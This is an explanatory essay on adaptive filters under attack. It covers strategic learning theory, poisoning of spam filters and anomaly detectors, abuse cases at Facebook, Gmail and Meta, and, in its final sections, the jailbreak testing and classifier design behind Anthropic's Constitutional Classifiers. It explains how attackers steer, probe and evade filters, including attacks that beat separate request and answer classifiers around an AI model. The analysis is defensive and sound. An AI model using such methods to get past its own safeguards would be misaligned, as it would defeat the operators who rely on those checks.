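Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent can gain by understanding a no-regret learner, a method with low regret like those in Farina and Perdomo's proof. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent can get on average by committing to a fixed mix of actions when the learner responds optimally to it.

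For the filter with two settings, suppose a strict week causes false positives that the operator considers as bad as 0.1 successful attacks. The strict setting prevents 0.4 more successes per attack than the other setting, so it is worthwhile only if attacks come in more than a quarter of weeks. An attacker can therefore attack in a random quarter of weeks, give the operator no reason to use the strict setting, and succeed 0.125 times a week on average, which is the Stackelberg value.

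Deng and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the game, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. If the learner has only two options, the opponent cannot do better in the long run. A no-regret filter would therefore hold the attacker to about 0.125 successes a week, compared with 0.167 under the rule with two quiet weeks.

The Stackelberg value can still be high. If the operator considers the false positives twice as bad, the attacker can attack in half of the weeks and succeed 0.25 times a week on average. A no-regret filter would then let through more attacks than the rule with two quiet weeks, because it weighs successful attacks against false positives.

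Some no-regret methods let the opponent gain more than the Stackelberg value when the learner has three or more options. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with attackers as the opponent and a three-setting filter as the learner. Each cell gives the attackers' payoff, then the filter's.

| Attackers' behaviour | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
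| Second | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. But suppose the attackers use the first behaviour for half of the game and the second for the rest. During the first half, setting A gets a slightly better record than C, while B's record gets worse by 1 every round. After the switch, A quickly loses its lead. B is now the best choice, but it needs the whole second half to make up for its earlier losses. The filter therefore uses C for most of that time, which gives the attackers 2 per round, or an average of about 1 over the whole game.

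This works against any mean-based learner, one that almost always picks the option that has performed best overall so far. Several standard no-regret methods are mean-based. A filter that retrains on all its past data may have a similar weakness, because the old data that keep it stable also slow its response when attackers change their behaviour.

A stricter standard, called no swap regret, prevents this exploitation. It compares each option with the alternatives only on the rounds in which the learner used that option. In the second half of the example, the filter would have earned 1 more per round by using B whenever it used C, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues proved that, in any game, an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value against a learner without swap regret. If the two sides' aims are exactly opposed, an opponent cannot beat that value against any no-regret learner.

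Finding the best way to exploit a learner is harder than finding one that works. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) listed as an open question whether the best strategy against mean-based learners can be found efficiently, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives hardness results for finding the best plan against a specified learner. This difficulty offers a defender limited reassurance, because the attackers in the example needed only one well-timed switch.

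### Why delayed feedback makes waiting less attractive

Waiting is worthwhile only for an attacker who values later successes enough. Let $\gamma$ be the value of a success next week relative to one today, which could be, for example, the chance that the attacker still has access by then. Against the filter that relaxes after two quiet weeks, waiting beats attacking every week only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.64.

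Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show how a defender can make far-sighted opponents behave almost as if they were short-sighted. The defender commits to a learning method that ignores the most recent feedback, so each action can affect the defender's choices only after a delay of $D$ rounds. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, everything the opponent can gain from that point on is worth at most

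$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

today. The opponent will therefore never sacrifice more than this amount now to mislead the defender. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds reduces it to just under 0.1. The argument works even though the opponent knows the learning method, so the defender does not have to keep the update rule secret.

The defender then has to learn from old data and from responses that are only nearly optimal. A simple way to do this is to run $D$ copies of a learning method in turn, but this can multiply the regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by collecting feedback in batches. In their version of strategic classification, the upper bound on regret grows only with the fourth root of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the opponent ten times as far-sighted but increases the bound by a factor of only about 1.8.

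For the filter with two settings, however, the delay would let through more attacks than it prevents. If the filter took 44 weeks to respond to an attack, an attacker with $\gamma$ at 0.9 would have no reason to skip a week. But the filter would stay lax for those 44 weeks, and about 22 attacks would succeed. A patient attacker would succeed only about 7 times in the same period against the rule that relaxes after two quiet weeks.

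The theory of Haghtalab and colleagues covers learning an opponent's preferences over many rounds, where any single response matters little. A filter that has just let an attack through needs to respond at once, but it can still be slow to act on good behaviour, which a patient attacker fakes. The rule with four quiet weeks tightens immediately and delays only the return to the lax setting.

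## Can attackers steer a filter that learns from them?

The patient attackers in the last section influence a filter only by choosing when to attack. If the filter retrains on the items it receives, they can also influence what it learns. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes attacks that exploit a filter's existing mistakes from attacks that create new ones through its training data. Unlike gaming a threshold, steering moves it, which affects everyone's requests until the operator notices or further training reverses the change.

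Some attackers steer a filter into missing attacks. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who first sends harmless messages containing the same words as a planned advertisement, in a different order. A filter that only counts words then learns to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail. This works only if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the spammer starts sending the advertisement, and it is harder if the advertisement needs words that mostly occur in spam.

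Other attackers want the filter to block harmless material. A company might try to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer. A spammer might make a filter so unreliable that its owner turns it off, which would let all spam through. The weekly filter from the section on retraining would be easy to steer this way, since a single harmful request that scored 0.55 would lower its threshold to 0.55.

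### One percent of the training mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this second kind of steering on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most telling words into a score for the whole message. It marks messages that score above an upper threshold as spam, those below a lower threshold as legitimate, and those in between as "unsure".

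The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains SpamBayes on all the mail its staff receive. Attackers could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and the filter always correctly learned their messages as spam. The messages still did damage because they contained thousands of ordinary words, and training on them raised each word's spam score.

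Rare words are the most vulnerable. Suppose a word has appeared in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. If the filter then trains on 101 attack messages containing the word, 91 percent of the messages with that word will be spam. If the word had appeared in 2,000 legitimate messages, the figure would be only about 5 percent.

The tests used real emails, with 10,000 messages in the training set, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the training set, made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. The words in these messages came from online discussion groups and included slang and misspellings. An attack using words from a standard English dictionary did less damage.

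Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack on smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 percent under the attackers' control. Only 47 percent of legitimate mail then came through normally, down from 97 percent. But the share of spam that the filter blocked rose from 80 to 99 percent. An operator who checked only for missed spam would have thought the filter was improving.

The attack is easier to notice than the 1 percent figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set combined. An attacker who wants to block only one message can send much shorter emails, but has to guess what that message will say. When the attacker guessed half of its words correctly and attack emails made up 1 percent of the training mail, the filter classed the target message as spam in 23 percent of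 cases and as unsure in 71 percent.

In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) pointed out that other researchers had described a very similar attack in 2004, and reported seeing no spammers use it in the four years since. Mason suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message, and thought that one of the study's defences might be worth adding anyway.

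Two years later, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduced four real emails that looked "suspiciously similar" to these attacks. None advertised anything, and three contained many rare words. The resemblance is a reason to take the attack seriously, but it does not show what the senders intended.

### Rejecting messages or resetting thresholds

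Mason was interested in a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding a message to the training data, the operator trains two small versions of the filter, one with the message and one without, and tests both on mail with known labels. If the version trained with the message makes substantially more mistakes, the operator discards it. Barreno and colleagues averaged the results over several samples, and counted an increase in mistakes as substantial if it was more than three standard deviations above the typical effect of ordinary mail.

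RONI caught every attack message that used a general word list. The table shows the results for the attack with words from discussion groups.

| Situation | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| No attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |
| Attack, no defence | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
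| Attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |

Even without an attack, RONI discarded about 3 percent of the training messages. It also made training about a hundred times slower, although the researchers had not tried to make it fast. RONI may also discard the first examples of a new type of spam because they look so unlike earlier spam. The filter would then take longer to learn about the attacks that retraining is meant to catch.

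RONI worked poorly against attacks on a single message. Even when the attackers knew every word of their target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and the filter still classified 79 percent of the targets as spam or unsure. RONI measures damage on mail that the operator already has, while this attack targets a message that has not arrived yet.

The other defence was an adaptive threshold. The attack raises the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues hoped that moving the thresholds would cancel the effect. They trained the filter on half of the mail and scored the other half. For any possible threshold $t$, let $S(t)$ be the number of spam messages that score below it and $H(t)$ the number of legitimate messages that score above it. The share of missed spam among all these mistakes is

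$$g(t) = \frac{S(t)}{S(t)+H(t)}.$$

In one version, the lower threshold was set where $g$ was 0.05 and the upper one where $g$ was 0.95. At the upper threshold, the filter therefore lets through 19 spam messages for every legitimate message it blocks.

In a preliminary test, this kept the filter from classing any legitimate message as spam, however many attack messages it had trained on. The filter marked only a moderate number of legitimate messages as unsure, but it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attackers controlled just 1 percent of the mail.

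New thresholds can fully correct an attack that raises every score by the same amount, but they cannot separate spam from legitimate mail once the two groups' scores overlap. A ratio of 19 to 1 then puts the upper threshold above most of the spam. If the email program delivers unsure messages to the inbox, users have to sort the spam themselves. The attackers wanted to cause false positives, and the adaptive threshold turned most of these into false negatives, which are nearly as useful to a spammer who wants the owner to give up on the filter.

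### Small shifts that add up

RONI is most likely to catch a message that does a lot of damage by itself. Attackers can spread the damage over many retrainings so that no single step stands out.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using data from Abilene, which carried internet traffic between 12 sites in the United States. The detector looked for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops working. It learned from a week of traffic how the loads on different links normally rise and fall together, and flagged traffic that departed too far from that pattern. An attacker who adds irregular traffic to one route during the training week can make large swings on that route look normal.

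Without such interference, the detector missed 4 percent of attacks. When the attacker added an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the affected links for one week, the detector missed 24 percent. Slow poisoning was more effective for the amount of traffic added. When traffic grew by only 5 percent a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. It discarded the traffic it had flagged before each retraining, but the extra traffic it had not flagged became part of the next week's baseline. Nelson later tested growth rates from 1 to 15 percent a week. Slower growth took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

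Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the gradual attack in *ANTIDOTE* on simulated traffic because six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They chose steady traffic because it should have been an easy case for the detector. Real traffic might make the effects of a slow attack harder for the attacker to predict, but it also gives the operator an innocent explanation for every small shift.

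The ANTIDOTE defence uses medians where the original detector uses averages and variances. If the largest of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 becomes 100, the average jumps from 3 to 22 but the median stays at 3. In tests with a single week of poisoning, ANTIDOTE did about as well as the original detector on clean data and much better on poisoned data.

Medians help most when the false data are extreme. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) tested an attack using false data that are never extreme. The system it studied gives each computer in a file-sharing network a position on a kind of map, so that the computers can estimate the delays between them. Each computer adjusts its position using the others' reports and ignores reports that a statistical filter identifies as outliers. The attackers sent reports that were only slightly wrong, but the error was always in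 the same direction and grew a little each time.

With no attackers, the median error in the estimated delays was 11 percent. When 5 percent of the computers belonged to attackers, the error rose to 28 percent after two hours and 57 percent after 14. Attackers who reported random positions controlled 11 percent of the network and faced no outlier filter, but they caused a median error of only about 22 percent.

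In another version, the attackers gradually moved some of their victims far from everyone else on the map. The other computers' filters then treated these victims as outliers and ignored their reports, even though the filters had accepted the attackers' reports as normal.

Neither system judges the content of messages, so these numbers do not apply to a spam filter or a filter for AI requests. But any filter that treats whatever it recently let through as normal use has the same weakness. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues describe it in neural networks that monitor industrial control systems. An attacker could feed these detectors false signals from compromised sensors while they retrain.

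### How far a limited share can move a filter

There is a limit to how far attackers can steer a filter if they supply only a small part of its data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates this limit for a simple detector that averages its data and blocks anything further than a fixed radius from that average. Attackers move the average by sending points that the detector barely accepts.

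First suppose that attackers supply all the new data. If the detector starts with $n$ points and never drops any, moving its average by $D$ radii takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ new points. For 1,000 starting points and a shift of three radii, this is about 19,000. If the detector instead drops an old point for every new one, the attackers typically need only $nD$, or 3,000. Dropping old data lets a filter keep up with real changes in traffic, but also makes it much easier to steer.

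The picture improves for the defender if harmless data keep arriving too. Let $\nu$ be the attackers' share of the new data. Harmless points pull the average back towards where it started, and the further it has moved, the harder they pull. The expected shift, measured in radii, is therefore never more than

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the attack goes on.

The proof allows for attackers who know the detector's exact state at all times. But it also assumes that harmless data do not change over time and all start out within one radius of the average. The radius must stay fixed, and the detector must keep learning from every harmless point, including any it would now block.

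For example, if a filter allows any item scoring within 0.30 of the recent average, and that average is 0.40, it blocks items above 0.70. Attackers who supply 10 percent of the data can be expected to raise the average by at most about 0.03 (0.11 times the 0.30 radius), which moves the threshold to about 0.73. To move it to 0.80, they would need to supply a quarter of the data.

Kloft and Laskov describe the last of these assumptions as artificial. In practice, once the average has moved, the filter blocks some harmless items and stops learning from them. They no longer pull it back, so the attackers make faster progress. The researchers therefore added a safeguard. If the filter blocks more than a share $\alpha$ of harmless items, the operator restores a safe version and pauses the learning. When harmless data are also spread symmetrically around the original average, the limit becomes

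$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\nu$ at 10 percent and $\alpha$ at 0.5 percent, this is 0.117 radii instead of 0.111. So an operator who watches for false positives can also limit steering meant to cause false negatives.

The formula worked well in a test on real requests to a research institute's web server. It predicted that attackers would need to control about 5 to 15 percent of the traffic, depending on which of 20 attack types they wanted to get past the detector. For one type, the predicted share was 15.2 percent, and the attack failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16.

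The formula uses the attackers' share of the training data, which can be much larger than their share of the traffic. Suppose a filter learns only from users' reports, and 100 of its 100,000 users report something in a given week. An attacker with 100 accounts can then supply half of the data, for which the formula allows a shift of a whole radius.

### False reports at Gmail

Spammers have tried to exploit user reports on a large scale. Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher, writes in the overview *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

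These attackers could try to get their messages labelled as legitimate by filing false "not spam" reports. The SpamBayes study ruled this out, since its attack messages always entered the training data as spam. Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers who could get their messages labelled as legitimate would be able to do more, including getting spam into inboxes.

Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers try to steer a major filter, but not that they succeed, because it omits the number of reports or accounts involved and whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail blocked.

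He recommends that operators limit how much any user or internet address can contribute to training. Before releasing a retrained filter, he says, they should compare its decisions with the old one's on the same traffic, and check that it still gives the right answers on a fixed collection of attacks and normal content. This last check resembles RONI, except that it tests a whole new version of the filter instead of each message. Like RONI, it can miss an attack on material that its test collection does not include.

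People also use reports to get harmless material penalised. Bursztein mentions a black-market post about how to use Google against a competitor, and a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. Some attackers buy fake likes for other people's posts, hoping the platform will punish the owners. Bursztein therefore advises platforms to check that reports are genuine and combine them with other signals before penalising anyone.

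No AI company appears to have published a comparable case of attackers steering a filter around an AI model through the traffic or feedback it retrains on. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because slow steering is easy to mistake for ordinary change and companies have little reason to publicise it. Attackers could try it on any filter that learns from live traffic, and one that adapts within a day, like the commercial filter that Ming and colleagues describe, would give them frequent chances.

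Careful labelling would stop the trick used against Gmail, but not the one used against SpamBayes, where every label was correct. An attacker could send clearly harmful requests that use the vocabulary of a harmless profession. Even if experts labelled each one, the filter could become stricter towards that profession, and the operator would then face pressure to loosen it.

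## What have spam and platform-abuse filters shown?

Email providers and social networks have run adaptive filters against professional criminals for many years, and some of their engineers have described what happened. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explains how Facebook looked for phishing, spam and fake accounts. The system checked everything that users read or wrote on the site, running 25 billion checks a day and up to 650,000 a second.

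### Four phases of an attack

Stein and colleagues divide a campaign against the site into four phases. In the attack phase, the operator has not noticed the campaign. In the detect phase, the operator knows about it but is still preparing a response, such as training a new model. The defence phase begins when the response takes effect and the campaign stops working. The mutate phase begins when the attackers realise this and start working on a new version that will get through.

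Attackers control the attack and detect phases, when little limits them except their own resources and general caps on how fast anyone can act on the site. The operator controls the defence and mutate phases, so it tries to make attacks unprofitable by shortening the first two phases and lengthening the last two. If a campaign works for eight hours and the attackers then need two days to notice the response and get around it, the campaign earns money only one seventh of the time. Halving the eight hours or doubling the two days would reduce that to one thirteenth.

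Stein and colleagues plotted one phishing campaign hour by hour. The attackers started with a few accounts and sent messages that linked to a page designed to steal passwords. They used the accounts they took over to send more messages, so the campaign grew exponentially. Facebook's system detected it in the eighth hour and responded at once. The volume then fell as the owners got their accounts back.

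Facebook could load new models without a restart, and parts of the system could feed them fresh training data every second. But fast retraining helps only once the filter has examples to train on, and the attackers got their eight hours because the system had not yet detected the campaign.

Stein and colleagues preferred a fast, rough response to a slower, more accurate one because attacks grew so quickly. They argue that a 2 percent false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. By then the attackers may also have changed their methods, which would make the training data less useful. And engineers who spend the day refining one classifier are not working on other attacks.

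This argument only works if the rough filter covers a small part of the traffic. If it were wrong on 2% of 25 billion daily checks, it would make 500 million mistakes a day. Facebook therefore used rules to restrict where each classifier applied. In one example, a private message goes to the spam folder only if it contains a link, scores above 0.41 on a classifier for fake accounts and above 0.74 on one for bad links. Each added condition keeps some harmless messages out of the spam folder, but it also gives attackers another way to evade the filter, since they need to lower only one of the two scores.

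### Hiding the response and raising the price

The defence phase lasts until the attackers notice that their campaign has stopped working, so Facebook tried to keep them from noticing. If it suspected an account of phishing, it could hide the account's messages from everyone but the account itself. The hidden messages still look delivered to the phisher, so a binary search for the filter's threshold fails.

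An attacker can get around this by checking from a second account whether the messages arrive. Stein and colleagues therefore also wanted to subvert "canaries", their term for the tests attackers use to see whether an attack still works. The deception also harms innocent users, because someone the filter wrongly suspects sees their messages as sent and has no reason to appeal.

To lengthen the mutate phase, Facebook looked for features that are hard for attackers to change. Phishers had been sending messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, which made them easy to filter. They responded by adding punctuation, formatting code and images, and by spreading the messages over more of the site's channels. Facebook then began to use spam reports, the senders' internet addresses and the signs of disguise. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but sending it from many internet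 addresses requires a botnet (a network of infected computers) or proxies around the world. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a set of slides for a security workshop, puts web addresses between these extremes, calling them "cheap" but text "cheaper".

Disguising an attack on Facebook could become easier once attackers had acquired the tools, whereas models of strategic classification usually treat the difficulty of a disguise as fixed. Some earlier phishing classifiers there relied on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, and attackers responded by logging in to stolen accounts through botnets and proxies. An attacker who has acquired a botnet to get past one filter can also use it against the next.

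Features that are hard to fake can also be slow to compute. Facebook could count how often a link had appeared in the past hour with a delay of only 10 to 15 milliseconds. Counting how many different users had posted it meant combining a whole day's posts, and the result could be up to a day old. Waiting for the feature that is harder to fake makes the mutate phase longer, but may also lengthen the attack phase.

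At Facebook, user reports were especially useful against malware, which runs on the victim's own computer and so uses the victim's internet address. Attackers tried to manipulate the reports, as spammers later did at Gmail. Facebook gave users reputations as reporters and limited how many reports they could make.

These judgements come from the people who built the system. They plotted only one campaign and give no figures for how long hidden responses fooled attackers or how much time the costly features gained.

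### How attackers changed as filters did

*The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's account of Google's early mail filtering, describes both slow and rapid change in spam. The slow change followed the spread of sender authentication, which lets a filter check whether an email came from its stated domain. Spammers began sending from free accounts at reputable email services, whose messages pass this check. The services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, so the spammers paid people to solve the puzzles or tricked them into doing so.

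The quick changes happened within campaigns. In a phishing attack on one bank's customers, for example, the sources and content of the emails could change every hour. The filter had to learn from few examples, many of them mislabeled. Google relied on users to correct the filter's mistakes, but many users rarely or never did. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Retraining could therefore make the filter worse even when nobody was trying to manipulate it.

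Malware adapted in a similar way. Koobface, which spread through Facebook and other social networks from 2008 to 2011, passed CAPTCHAs on to the owner of the infected computer. It displayed a warning that the computer would shut down unless the owner solved the puzzle, and many complied. Stein and colleagues report that Koobface solved CAPTCHAs about as successfully as people do.

In 2011, fake accounts on Facebook were younger on average than genuine ones because the system kept deleting them. The same cycle continues fifteen years later on a larger scale. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, believes that someone was letting them age for later use in scams. A dormant account does almost nothing that a filter could score, but many of these had names made of unpronounceable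 combinations of Hindi letters. Attackers can easily correct that mistake now that Meta has published it.

Scammers also adapted when Meta got better at detecting fake videos of celebrities. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent, but scammers increasingly posed as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead. The drop in reports therefore probably overstates how much this kind of fraud declined.

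In Taiwan, scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of convenience stores and registered slightly altered web addresses as quickly as Meta blocked the old ones. Meta blocked more than 10,000 addresses and began checking newly registered ones for the same pattern. When it catches an address this way, it prevents the attack from starting. Meta still concludes from its cases that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them."

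### Did attackers probe the thresholds?

All of these attackers adapted, but attackers can adapt to a filter without locating its threshold. A scammer whose web address stops working can register another without knowing how the filter scored the first one. The evidence that attackers deliberately probe filters is much weaker than the evidence that they adapt.

Taylor and colleagues mention that spammers "regularly test if their messages are delivered", though they give no figures. This risk influenced what Google showed its users. Sorting the spam folder by score would have made it easier to find legitimate messages caught by mistake, and including the score with each email would have helped people who read their mail in other programs. But spammers could have used either feature to see how close a test message had come to passing.

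A delivery test shows only whether one message got past the filter, but that may be all most spammers need. Unlike the spammers Lowd and Meek simulated, they don't have to keep their changes close to the minimum needed to get through.

Meta's 2026 report includes one case in which attackers might have systematically measured the filter. A network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud, and put coded strings in its posts. Meta believes the strings tracked campaigns, much as marketers track ad delivery. The operators could also have used them to learn which kinds of post got past the filter, but Meta describes the strings only as a means of coordination.

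The clearest evidence that attackers will pay to test their work against filters comes from malware. Legitimate scanning services run a file through many antivirus products and share it with the companies that make those products, so a criminal who tests new malware there exposes it to them. Other services offer the same test and promise to keep the file private. One of them, Scan4You, operated from 2009 to 2016, and in 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. In May 2025, American authorities working with the Netherlands and Finland seized websites including that of AVCheck, another such service. According to the US Department of Justice, investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm that the seized sites served cybercriminals.

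These services can exist because antivirus software runs on the customer's computer, so anyone can get a copy and test files against it without the maker seeing. Criminals can then start a campaign with a file they already know will pass, though they have to test again after each update. Spammers who probe Gmail or Facebook cannot test in private, because every test message passes through the operator's own system.

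### Meta's emergency thresholds

After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, a rare public example of a platform doing this in a crisis. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists four affected policies, covering graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. Its *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision records that Meta had still not restored the old thresholds on 11 December, more than two months later.

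The Board gives no figures, but the press obtained some. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta cut its threshold for offensive content from 80 to 40 percent in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. When violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold there to 25 percent. A spokesperson said this was because more comments from Palestinians had broken the rules.

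In effect, violations by some people in a region make the filter stricter for everyone there. A harmless comment that scored 0.30 would have passed in Israel but not in the Palestinian territories. Someone who wanted to silence Palestinian users could, in principle, have posted abuse from the territories to push the threshold down. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone did this, or that attackers found the new thresholds and stayed just under them.

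The Intercept (2023) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the classifier to work properly. When The Intercept searched Instagram for a Hebrew hashtag roughly meaning "erase Gaza", it found dozens of results. The people who posted them may not have known the classifier wasn't in use. A gap like this can let harmful material through without anyone probing for it.

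No published figure shows how many false positives the lower thresholds caused. Even the two mistaken removals that the Board reviewed may have had other causes. In the first case, Meta removed a video of injured and dead people outside Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. It automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. In the second case, the video showed a woman being taken hostage, and Meta apparently removed it because it matched a copy in a bank of prohibited videos.

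Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship by Meta of online content, most of it supporting Palestinians. It cautions that the cases are not necessarily representative. They also came from over 60 countries, while the lower thresholds applied only to posts from Israel and Gaza, so the total can't be used to estimate how many errors those thresholds caused.

Meta tried to limit the harm to people whose posts it removed by mistake. When a video matched the bank of prohibited videos, the company deleted it without recording a strike, which can lead to account suspension. The Oversight Board considered this helpful but insufficient, because people still could not share evidence of possible human rights abuses. The lack of a strike also meant that anyone who tried to get an altered copy of a prohibited video past the filter risked losing only the post.

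Meta was also slow to tell users that it had relaxed a rule. On about 20 October, it began allowing selected accounts to post hostage videos with a warning screen. It extended this to everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. Anyone who kept posting such videos could have discovered the change weeks before the announcement.

### Raising the thresholds again

In January 2025, Meta announced a change in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content, and admitted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". For less serious violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting.

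Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March. The prevalence of most kinds of prohibited content barely changed. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta blamed on a spike in sharing in March. Graphic violence rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes.

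The figures for that first quarter now look too reassuring, at least for graphic violence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts its prevalence on Facebook at 0.19–0.20 percent before adjustments to the detection technology reduced it to 0.15–0.16 percent in the last quarter of 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase came from higher thresholds, since Meta had also switched off some automated systems and the amount of violent material people share varies with events. None of these figures separate deliberate evasion from ordinary posts that the looser filter let through.

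Meta now also estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier estimate of one or two in ten, because that was a share of removals and this is a share of all content. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even 0.1 percent would be hundreds of millions of mistakes. For a brief period at the end of 2025, a software bug more than doubled false positives. An attacker who noticed the filter becoming stricter then could easily have mistaken the bug for a response to an attack.

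## What have the filters around AI models shown?

A filter around an AI model has to check both the user's request and the model's answer, whereas a social network's filter checks a finished post. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which an input classifier scores the request before the model responds, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. The model is also trained to refuse some requests itself, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the filter.

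The system is named after its "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that Anthropic allows and forbids. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many example requests and answers of each kind, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. When a new attack appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect many real ones.

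In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased the computation required by 23.7 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### A week of attacks on a fixed filter

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a version of its filter that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody did in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, or roughly one success for every 75,000 chats. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions, and another had one that Anthropic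 considered borderline.

Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, so anything participants learned about them remained true until the end. Participants also received automatic grades showing whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions.

Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the system if it found a weakness. It is hard to say whether that would have stopped the four winners. Nobody had answered all eight questions before the sixth day, so an earlier update would have had to rely on partial successes and failed attempts.

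### Reading the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced two kinds of successful attack to the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. A request can look harmless until the answer shows what it meant, and an answer can look harmless without the request. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then keeps scoring the answer together with the request as the answer is generated.

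Attacks that exploited the old division also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but it answered only 32.3 percent correctly under one disguise and 49 percent under another. Strategic classification assumes that attackers give something up when they use a disguise, and these losses are a measured example. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers who keep looking may find ones that reduce accuracy less.

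The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computation than the old pair. The researchers cut this with a two-stage system, whose final version starts with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run. It averages its scores over recent words to keep one odd word from ending a conversation. If the average passes a first threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

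$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Crossing the first threshold only triggers a closer look, so Anthropic can set it low without blocking harmless users. The first-stage probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

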